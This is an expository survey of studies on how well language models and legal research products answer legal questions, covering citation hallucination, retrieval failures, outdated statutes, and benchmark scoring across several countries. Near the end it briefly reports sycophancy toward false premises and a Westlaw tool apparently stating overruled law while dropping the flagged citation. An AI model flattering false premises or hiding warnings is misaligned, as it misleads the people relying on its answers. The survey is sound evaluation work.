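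GPT-5.4 cited the correct provision 90.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 49B 23.1%, so the 53.2% average is a poor guide to any particular model. The top result calls for some caution because GPT-5.4 marked its own citations, and a model that gets an article wrong when answering might make the same mistake when marking. Manrique and colleagues found no sign of favoritism in the overall marks, where GPT-5.4 marked its own answers more harshly than most others.

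The human team and the marker agreed in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In the other 9%, the marker missed a bad citation that the humans caught. It never raised a false alarm, so the true share of correct citations may be somewhat below 53.2%.

### Why an article number is harder than a concept

On Colombian law, models did best on questions of medium difficulty rather than on simple factual ones. Among the 22 types of short-answer question, their average score was highest, at 0.51, for explaining the difference between two legal concepts and lowest, at 0.24, for naming the judge who decided a case. They scored 0.28 on saying whether a rule on some subject exists, about the same as on much harder tasks such as identifying the central legal problem in a dispute.

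Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for one exact fact. Three asked for the name of the judge who wrote a particular ruling, and four asked for an article number from Law 2220 of 2022, a statute on conciliation (a way of settling disputes out of court). One of those four asked which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The answer is Article 28, and the models' average score was 0.09.

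A model that has rarely been trained on the right article number can only produce a plausible one, as with the year of an obscure court case. Nothing about the subject of conciliators indicates that the article is number 28 rather than 27 or 30. A concept is easier because textbooks, judgments and lecture notes explain the difference between void and voidable contracts repeatedly, in different words, and a model can put together a decent explanation from any of them.

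Part of the difference comes from the marking, since an explanation can earn partial credit and a number can't. The instructions also required three to five sentences, even when the reference answer was little more than a name, and every extra statement lowers the overlap with that answer. The conciliator question, at least as printed in the paper, doesn't name the law it refers to. But the citation results don't depend on this scoring, and they show the same weakness.

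It is an awkward weakness for a reader, who needs the article number to check everything else.

### Exam answers in Japan and Poland

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three models on 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each question is a long story in which the model has to find several legal issues. One concerns a trader who agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen. The models wrote 189 answers, which seven legal experts from a Japanese university marked, each taking one subject. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam anything below 25 is an automatic fail.

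The models were GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old now, so their exam marks are weak evidence about current systems. A law graduate also checked every mention of a law or precedent and counted it as a hallucination if its name or number matched nothing real, or if the answer misquoted it. By this definition, 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws were hallucinations, compared with 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. The count excludes real provisions that didn't support the argument, which made up nearly all the bad citations in Colombia, so the other 85% of mentions of laws weren't necessarily good citations.

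Precedents are probably harder for the same reason that article numbers are. A country has a limited number of major statutes, and people constantly cite the same articles, but hardly anyone discusses most of its vast number of court decisions.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether providing the text of the law helped. They gave all three models sample exam answers and, in a second condition, added the relevant statutory articles.

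| Model | Hallucinated mentions, samples only | Hallucinated mentions, with statutes | Exam mark, samples only | Exam mark, with statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The rate fell for every model, but only Claude 3 Opus improved much on the exam itself. Having the right article didn't make a model good at applying it to the mushrooms. A legally trained researcher had picked the articles by hand, which is about the most favorable help possible, so a system that has to find them itself may do worse.

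GPT-4o's low hallucination rate does not count in its favor, because the model made far fewer legal references than o3 and got much lower marks. A model can keep this rate down by citing very little, which is one reason to be suspicious of the rate when it is reported without a measure of answer quality.

The Polish exam is narrower. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, take a 50-question multiple-choice test and then write a judgment in a fictional case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the 2025 exam. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 got 72% from memory and the other two got 64%. Most questions had three options and some had two, so guessing would have earned at least a third of the marks.

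In the written part, the models could use a collection of statutes and earlier rulings, but they still failed. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. Passing requires 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three models got zero for their use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist, while GPT-4.1 cited barely relevant rulings and resolved a problem that the case didn't contain.

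For language and style, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Claude each scored 7 out of 10. The examiners, who are professional adjudicators, admitted that the texts had looked legally sound to them at first, so a person without legal training has little chance of spotting the problem from the prose.

The models wrote judgments for only one case, and the examiners knew that machines had written them, which may have affected the marks. Still, the difference in results between the two parts of the exam fits the Colombian findings. Karp and colleagues also point to Brazil, where a model passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did poorly at drafting a petition.

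Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same three judgments, using the examiners' criteria and a correct analysis of the case. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero. In Colombia the automatic marker had been stricter than the humans, so there is no simple correction. Legal test scores given only by a model deserve little trust unless lawyers have checked a decent sample.

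### The newest models on Thai law

The best evidence on current models comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from decisions of three Thai courts. Each question gives the facts and the date of the decision. The model must say how the case should be decided, explain why and cite the sections of law that apply. Three models each mark the answer from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, and the median mark is the score. An answer with the wrong outcome can score at most 4, and a score of 7 to 8 is "good".

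The researchers ran the test in several ways, including one in which models could search the statutes. These results are from memory:

| Model | Score out of 10 | Cited sections that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.25 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 1 of 3,692 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.08 | 14.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.23 | 53.0% |
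| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 23.8% |

The leading models now almost never invent Thai statutes, and the best of them write answers that would earn a good mark in a bar exam. The American and Japanese results would not have led readers to expect this. Findings about models from 2024 or 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what the best models do now.

The improvement is uneven, though. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company as the leaders, scored 3.49 from memory, and no model with freely downloadable weights scored above 3.92. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between strong and weak models on German law.

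A model can cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. When models worked from memory, the best score for matching the court's citations was 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because the strong models tend to cite related sections that the court didn't mention. The test also counts only statutes. In Japan, most of the incorrect citations were to precedents, so Claude Fable 5.1's result of zero doesn't show that it cites court cases reliably.

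There are other reasons for some caution about the top scores. Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep the 500 questions secret so that no developer can train a model on them, but the court decisions behind them are public, so a model may have been trained on some of the judgments and memorized the outcomes. Claude models also selected the cases and turned them into questions, which might give other Claude models a slight advantage, although people checked every item. Models also marked the answers, though the team had compared these models with human examiners in earlier work.

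When the researchers gave the models the exact sections of law that each court had relied on, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 7.40 to 8.04. Most of the marks it still lost were for applying the law incorrectly rather than failing to recall it. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained nearly two points, so it had lost more marks than Fable because of gaps in its recall.

Extra training on Thai or legal texts improved scores little, so the word "legal" in a model's name is a poor guide to how well it knows the law, as it is for consumer products. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which its makers had trained on Thai legal text, scored within 0.05 points of the general model it came from. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash, did slightly worse from memory than the original. Two small Thai models scored about half a point higher than a comparable general model, but still below 2.

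The Thai test also marks each answer against the law in force on the day of the court's decision. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found none that does this. The date matters because half of the 156,650 Thai court decisions they examined cite law that has since changed. Their own earlier benchmark used the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of its citations are out of date. One of these is to the section on the minimum age for marriage, so a model that gives the current age would be marked wrong.

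## Experiments with systems that look the law up

Smaller models lost many marks on the Thai test because they couldn't recall the law. Retrieval lets them look it up instead. Experiments from 2026 show that this usually helps, but the gain varies greatly between models, and the search can introduce new errors.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a parent asks how old a child must be to consent to the processing of their own personal data. Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at 16 for online services but lets each EU country choose a lower age, down to 13. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) describes a typical system for answering such questions.

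The software first splits the law into chunks. Das and colleagues used chunks of 600 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 450 English words, with neighboring chunks overlapping by 120 tokens. A split can still separate a rule from its exception. If the sentence about 13 is in a chunk that the search doesn't return, the model will probably answer "16", which is wrong in any country that has lowered the age.

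The search then ranks the chunks by keyword or by meaning. Article 8 never uses the phrase "minimum age", so a keyword search has to find it through words such as "child" and "consent". Keyword search still did better on the GDPR. Its top ten chunks contained 82% to 86% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for search by meaning.

Searches miss far more when the question is a long story. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested eight search methods on 81 practice exam cases in German public law. The best method returned 50 passages per case, but these included only 24% of the provisions cited in the reference solutions. One likely reason is that statutes rarely use the terms lawyers use to discuss a problem. The kinds of legal concepts these cases raise appear by name in 0.39% of the statute passages but in 38.5% of court decisions.

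The right passage may also be missing from the collection. State law made up 39% of the provisions that the German solutions cited, so a collection of federal statutes contained only 54% of what a model needed. Adding Bavaria's statutes raised this to 91%. Without them, the search can only return federal provisions that look relevant, and the user can't see what is missing. However, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) shows that a system can cover many jurisdictions well. Its system, built around the structure of statutes, reached 83% accuracy on unemployment law across the 50 US states, or 92% after a check of its apparent errors.

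Finally, the model writes the answer, and it may misread a passage, ignore it or add something that isn't there. It could read Article 8 and tell the parent that the age is 13 throughout the EU. When Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models nearly all the provisions in the reference solution, none cited even half of them.

### The right section from the wrong year

A search can also find the right section in the wrong version. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court decided a case about a woman who had died without a spouse, children or parents. Her sister claimed the woman's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund and lost, because the law didn't list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model using today's text will give the wrong answer, that the sister should have won.

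Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by giving 13 freely downloadable models the sections each court had relied on, in either the old or the current text. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the models scored 0.45 points out of 10 lower with the current text than with the old, but they scored no lower where it had changed only the wording. Where the law had been repealed, they scored 0.79 points lower, because the current statutes no longer contained the sections. The models cited nearly the same sections with either text, so a reader who checked only the section numbers would have missed the problem.

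A search that takes account of dates can largely prevent models from relying on the wrong version of a law. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax law as it stood at a particular time. For example, France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022, though most of the questions concerned more obscure figures. When the search selected the version in force at the relevant time, the models answered 98.3% of the questions correctly.

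The models scored 3.0% from memory and 2.7% with only the current text. These scores are low by design, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and for all but one of them the answer no longer appeared in the current law. The scores don't measure how often models get tax questions wrong in ordinary use.

The questions also stated the date, which people often don't think to do. Even then, today's law doesn't always apply. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that new statutes generally don't govern past events, although there are exceptions. For example, an English tenant whose tenancy ended in early 2026 may need the rules from before May 1 of that year, even if the dispute continues after that date.

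### Eight systems on two bodies of law

The most detailed count of errors in such systems comes from Luxembourg. The ClaimRAG-LAW dataset has 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them. Das and colleagues built eight systems by pairing each of the two search methods with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B).

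*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) then analyzed the answers claim by claim. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own, such as "the age is 16". Software based on another model compared each claim with the reference answer and the retrieved passages. A claim is contradicted if it conflicts with these texts, and unsupported if they neither confirm nor contradict it. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the model that wrote the answer may have remembered a correct detail that the texts don't mention.

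The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the share of answers with at least one such claim.

| Search and model | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Keyword, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| Keyword, Mixtral | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Keyword, Llama | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
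| Meaning, GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| Meaning, GPT-4o | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Meaning, Mixtral | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Meaning, Llama | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, with an unsupported or contradicted claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. The two worst results were both for Llama, with such claims in close to half of the answers.

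In the leading system's GDPR answers, only 1.5% of claims were bad, but each answer contained about 18 claims, so a few bad claims could affect many answers. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being bad, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one bad claim. The actual figure was slightly lower because bad claims tended to occur together, although half of the 30 affected answers contained only one. The worst answer, from GPT-5 with search by meaning, had nine.

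Poor search results may partly explain why Llama and Mixtral did badly on the civil code. The keyword search found about 65% of the needed facts in their runs, but about 91% in the GPT-4o and GPT-5 runs. All four models should have received the same passages, and Das and colleagues don't explain the difference. Search by meaning found about 80% of the facts for every model, and with it Mixtral's rate fell from 41.1% to 13.7%.

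Das and colleagues also report separate rates for contradicted claims, which would be the more serious errors, but these rates are unreliable. They report that the leading system contradicted the evidence in 16.6% of its civil code answers, which is impossible if only 8.3% had an unsupported or contradicted claim. The checking software also did poorly when tested against an expert's labels on GDPR claims, catching one of seven real contradictions and raising about 37 false alarms.

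The combined rates are more believable, but they leave out misapplied rules. If a model copies a rule from a retrieved passage and applies it to a situation the rule doesn't cover, the software doesn't count an error, because the passage supports the claim. Nearly half of the leading system's GDPR claims came from a relevant passage but didn't appear in the reference answer. Many of these were probably true extra details, but the method can't distinguish them from misapplied rules. The 20.1% therefore doesn't measure how many answers would have misled someone.

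### The same systems on new questions

An outside legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half about the GDPR and half about the civil code, and the researchers put them to six of the eight systems. GPT-5 with keyword search had a bad claim in 22.5% of its GDPR answers and 33.8% of its civil code answers. Its civil code rate was about four times what it had been earlier. GPT-4o with search by meaning had the lowest rates this time, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code.

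Das and colleagues say that the ranking of the systems stayed consistent, but on the civil code their leading system fell from first place to a tie for second-worst. Relevant passages were probably easier to find for the original questions, because GPT-4 had written them from the legal texts and may have reused their wording. This can't fully explain the drop, since GPT-4o with the same keyword search had a rate of only 9.9%. GPT-5 wrote longer answers to the new civil code questions, and a larger share of its claims lacked support. With 71 questions on each text, small differences between systems could be due to chance, but a difference between 24 affected answers and 7 is unlikely to be.

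### Questions with a false premise

One question in the dataset asks how the GDPR requires organizations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, so a good answer has to correct the premise. Many of the systems answered as if the requirement existed.

Retrieval doesn't easily fix this, because a law seldom lists the duties it doesn't impose. A search for the public registry will probably return real articles on assessments and safeguards. These may make the premise look more plausible, and the model has to detect that none of them mentions a registry.

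The original dataset had only 13 false-premise questions, eight on the GDPR and five on the civil code, which is too few to show much. GPT-5 with keyword search had no bad claims in its 13 answers, while Mixtral with keyword search had at least one in each of its five civil code answers.

The expert's new set had many more of these questions, including 26 on the GDPR. The system that previously had a perfect record made a bad claim in 30.8% of its GDPR answers and 32.3% of its civil code answers. Its perfect record was therefore due at least partly to luck or easier questions.

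Questions with false premises had the highest rate of bad answers for all six systems on the GDPR part of the new set, but for only two on the civil code part. There, the leading system did much worse on questions of simple fact (57.1%). The software counted unsupported claims rather than accepted premises, so an answer that correctly denied the registry and then added an unsupported detail would still have counted as bad.

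### Whether citizens' questions do worse

Each question in the original dataset has a label for the kind of person who might ask it: a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert. Citizens' questions had a higher rate of affected answers than experts' questions in only four of 16 comparisons, across eight systems and two texts. For citizens, then, the results mostly don't support Das and colleagues' conclusion that questions from people without legal expertise were particularly challenging.

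| Search and model | GDPR, experts | GDPR, citizens | Civil code, experts | Civil code, citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Keyword, GPT-4o | 34.6% | 20.0% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Keyword, Mixtral | 28.9% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 71.4% |
| Keyword, Llama | 30.8% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 80.0% |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 38.5% | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% |
| Meaning, GPT-4o | 23.1% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 2.9% |
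| Meaning, Mixtral | 11.5% | 25.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Meaning, Llama | 44.2% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 22.9% |

The two largest gaps to citizens' disadvantage are those for Llama and Mixtral on the civil code, and both come from runs in which the keyword search worked unusually badly. The samples are also small, with 20 citizens' questions on the GDPR and 35 on the civil code.

The citizens' questions were mostly short requests for a fact, such as the age of consent, and GPT-4 had written them in clear language. A real person might describe a quarrel with an ex-partner over a child's social media account and never mention data protection. The results therefore don't show that retrieval systems serve ordinary people better than they serve lawyers.

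### What search adds to current models

The four models in the Luxembourg study date from 2023 to 2025, so its rates are not estimates for a current chatbot. Llama 3.1 8B is also very small, so its results are more relevant to free or built-in assistants than to the best of the paid ones. Retrieval can fail in the same ways in any year, but how often those failures lead to a wrong answer changes over time.

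In a newer study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues let 33 models search a database of Thai statutes any number of times. Each search returned the ten closest sections, and the software limited the results to the law in force on the day of the court's decision. The scores are out of 10.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's own sections | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
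| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |

Search raised the scores of 27 models by between 0.21 and 2.60 points and slightly lowered those of the other six. Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.38 points because it could already state much of the law correctly without search. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, gained the most. With search, it scored far higher than Claude Haiku 5.5, though both cost about two cents per case.

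The six models that did worse were all small. Four never used the search tool, so they still answered from memory, and one searched in about a third of cases. Models that rarely or never searched still invented between 2% and 24% of the sections they cited, while the commercial models invented almost none.

Even when given the sections of law the court used, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in only 72% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model.

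Retrieval helped less in the German exam test. The largest gain was 4.1 points out of 100, and three of the seven models didn't improve significantly with any search method. Giving the models the provisions from the reference solutions raised their scores by only about 2 to 6 points. All seven were fairly weak, scoring between 22 and 44 without retrieval. Zubaer and colleagues didn't test retrieval with the two strongest models in their study, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 76 and 67 without it. Other models marked the essays, and there were no human grades to compare with their marks.

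The way the systems searched may explain part of the difference. In the German test, software chose the passages before the model began to write. The models in the Thai test could read a result and search again if something was missing. Current chatbots with web search can often do this too, so in that respect the Thai test is closer to what people use.

In another respect, it is much easier. The Thai database contained only statutes, all in the correct version, so the models never had to decide whether to trust a page. A chatbot that searches the open web may find an old answer to someone else's question. A third of the Vietnamese legal answers examined in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) cite a law that is no longer in force.

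## How professional platforms compare with chatbots and lawyers

Tests so far only partly support the expectation that a professional platform's maintained database should make it safer than a chatbot that may draw on any web page. In 2024, three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between a sixth and a third of a set of hard questions. In 2025, ChatGPT was about as accurate as three smaller legal products, though the legal products cited better sources. Almost all the evidence concerns US law, and much of it comes from companies that sell legal AI or tests of it.

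### The first independent test

Shortly before Magesh and colleagues began *Hallucination-Free?*, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool "to nearly zero". Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis had published evidence for such claims. The researchers compiled 202 questions about US law and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing, so that they couldn't later select only questions the products got wrong. They say theirs is the first study of its kind to register its questions in advance.

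Eighty of the questions were general research, such as bar exam problems. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, for example because courts in different regions disagree or because a court has overruled a case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

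The researchers pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. They also gave the questions to GPT-4, which had to answer without looking anything up.

An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and its source supported it. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage would be accurate if it cited Obergefell v. Hodges, the 2015 decision that established the right, but a hallucination if it cited Miranda v. Arizona, which is about police questioning. Refusals and answers without citations were classed as incomplete. A fourth marker checked 48 answers without seeing the first three markers' labels and agreed with 85% of those labels, which is good for such detailed work.

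| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and 17% hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because it often failed to give a complete answer. The last column, calculated from the other three, adjusts for incomplete answers. By that measure, both Thomson Reuters products hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

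All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. That is a poor result for paid databases, especially since GPT-4 may have guessed more because the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, so longer answers had more chances to fail. They also take longer to check.

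Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, so the rates don't measure how often a platform would err on a lawyer's own questions. The study also doesn't show whether a platform beats a chatbot that can search the web, because GPT-4 couldn't do so in the test.

### Where the platforms went wrong

Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with its answers and sort the likely causes of hallucinations into four groups. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

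| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't govern the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Most of Lexis+ AI's errors came from its search, which can fail in all the ways the retrieval experiments showed. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal law, the tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept with a similar name. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it described and cited a real case, but the case was about deadlines in the tax court and didn't govern the question.

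Westlaw more often found useful documents and then misread them. In a case about the online game Second Life, the company behind the game had announced that it would recognize players' rights in what they created, but Westlaw attributed this position to the court. In another answer, it described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer would easily spot that error, but most were harder to see. Several summaries gave the opposite of what the cited court had decided.

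The most troubling pattern involves the citator, the feature that flags overruled cases and one of the main reasons to pay for a platform. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the software removed the warning but left the bad law in the answer, and readers had no link to check for the statements most likely to be false.

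Sycophancy was rare. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected false premises in the questions, and accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other kind. However, the marking was more generous here, since a refusal also counted as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources. An absurd premise, such as one about stolen sunlight, is also easier to reject than a reasonable one, such as a tenant's belief that the landlord holds the bond.

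### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its main research tool. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and called AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work". The objection was fair, because Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guides by the company's own editors, which explains many of its incomplete answers.

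Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research. It was about twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied in a Thomson Reuters post that the company's own tests had found about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. That may well be true, but only the company knows what its customers ask, and the post includes neither the test questions nor the marking rules. It is also unclear whether a correct answer with an unsuitable citation would have counted as accurate.

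LexisNexis used the study as advertising. In the headline of *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company claimed that its product gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Further down, it wrote that "our promise to you is not perfection" and promised only that its linked citations are free of hallucinations. It also announced that a second-generation assistant had already replaced the one in the study.

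Thomson Reuters also now promotes a newer product, CoCounsel Legal. The rates of 17% to 33% therefore apply to software that neither company still sells. They are still good evidence that a reputable database doesn't guarantee a sound answer, but we can infer little from them about the platforms a lawyer might buy today.

### ChatGPT, three legal products and a group of lawyers

The study closest to a direct comparison between platforms and a chatbot that can search is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Vals AI tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and the team version of ChatGPT, which searches the web by default. Large US law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Hastings, supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question because of a mistake in its wording. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions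 within two weeks, using any research tool that didn't rely on generative AI.

Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score and "authoritativeness", meaning citing relevant and valid sources, 40%. The remaining 10% was for whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client without changes.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On the questions they answered, the legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's accuracy was higher than the legal products' average on five of the ten question types.

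Markers gave each answer 0 to 3 points, and the accuracy score is the percentage of available points earned, not the percentage of answers that were right. An answer that reached the right conclusion with some minor errors got 2 points, or 67%. A product could therefore score 80% with very few wrong conclusions and many minor errors, or with mostly perfect answers and a fair number of bad ones.

The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. Sources make up 40% of the overall score, so this lead adds 2.4 points, which is most of the small gap in overall scores. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only for questions that needed the latest information, probably because the legal products tend to search only their own databases.

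In one published example, the question was where to find the 2025 and 2026 limits on campaign contributions and what the limit was for political action committees. All the legal products answered correctly, while ChatGPT sent the user to the Federal Election Commission's website. In another, the question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. ChatGPT found the two states whose laws were still in force but cited only an article about those laws. The legal products missed at least one state or found none.

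Every question included an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question." This helped the products avoid the wrong state's law, but few tenants would think to include one. On the fourteen questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose score didn't drop.

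LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that lawyers scored lower than AI products, including on accuracy alone. The products beat the lawyers on three quarters of the questions, but some of the difference came from style. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofits, the lawyers gave a short answer without the exceptions and got 18%, while the AI products wrote at length and got at least 80%. The lawyers had fewer zero scores and did far better on some questions. They got full marks on a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker because they recognized that it concerned securities, while some of the products thought it concerned real estate. All the lawyers came from one firm, and they couldn't ask follow-up questions as they would with a client.

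The study's biggest weakness is who took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing, including LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Vals AI had invited the most widely used vendors. Some had signed up when legal research was part of an earlier, broader study, then chose not to take part once it became a separate one. Vendors could also withdraw after testing and before publication, so the results could leave out products that did badly. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is also its customer, but doesn't name it.

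The study therefore can't show whether Westlaw or Lexis would have done better than ChatGPT, but it shows that one specialized legal research product on sale in July 2025 was no more accurate than a general chatbot.

### How all-pass scoring works

Since then, the most active public testing has shifted from products to the models behind them. These tests count an answer as correct only if it meets every item on the grader's list (all-pass scoring), so scores can look alarmingly low to readers used to partial credit.

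Take the Californian deposit question again, and suppose a grader's list has five items. The answers are invented.

| Item | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 21 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deductions need an itemized statement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deductions above $125 need invoices or receipts | Yes | No | Yes |
| A good-faith estimate can extend the time for receipts | Yes | Yes | No |
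| Bad faith can cost the landlord up to twice the deposit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial credit | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| All-pass | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

The same three answers average 87% with partial credit, but only one counts as correct under all-pass scoring. Everything in all three could still be true.

Which score is more useful depends on what the answer leaves out. Answer C could lead a tenant to sue on day 30 and lose, so it deserves to fail. Answer B would not harm a tenant whose landlord had sent nothing. Both answers fail under all-pass scoring. That standard is sensible for a lawyer who has to rely on the whole answer, but a failed answer isn't necessarily harmful.

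Longer lists make the standard much harder to meet. If a model has a chance *p* of meeting each of *n* independent items, its chance of meeting them all is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 95%, that chance is 77% for five items and 21% for thirty.

### The best models on US legal research

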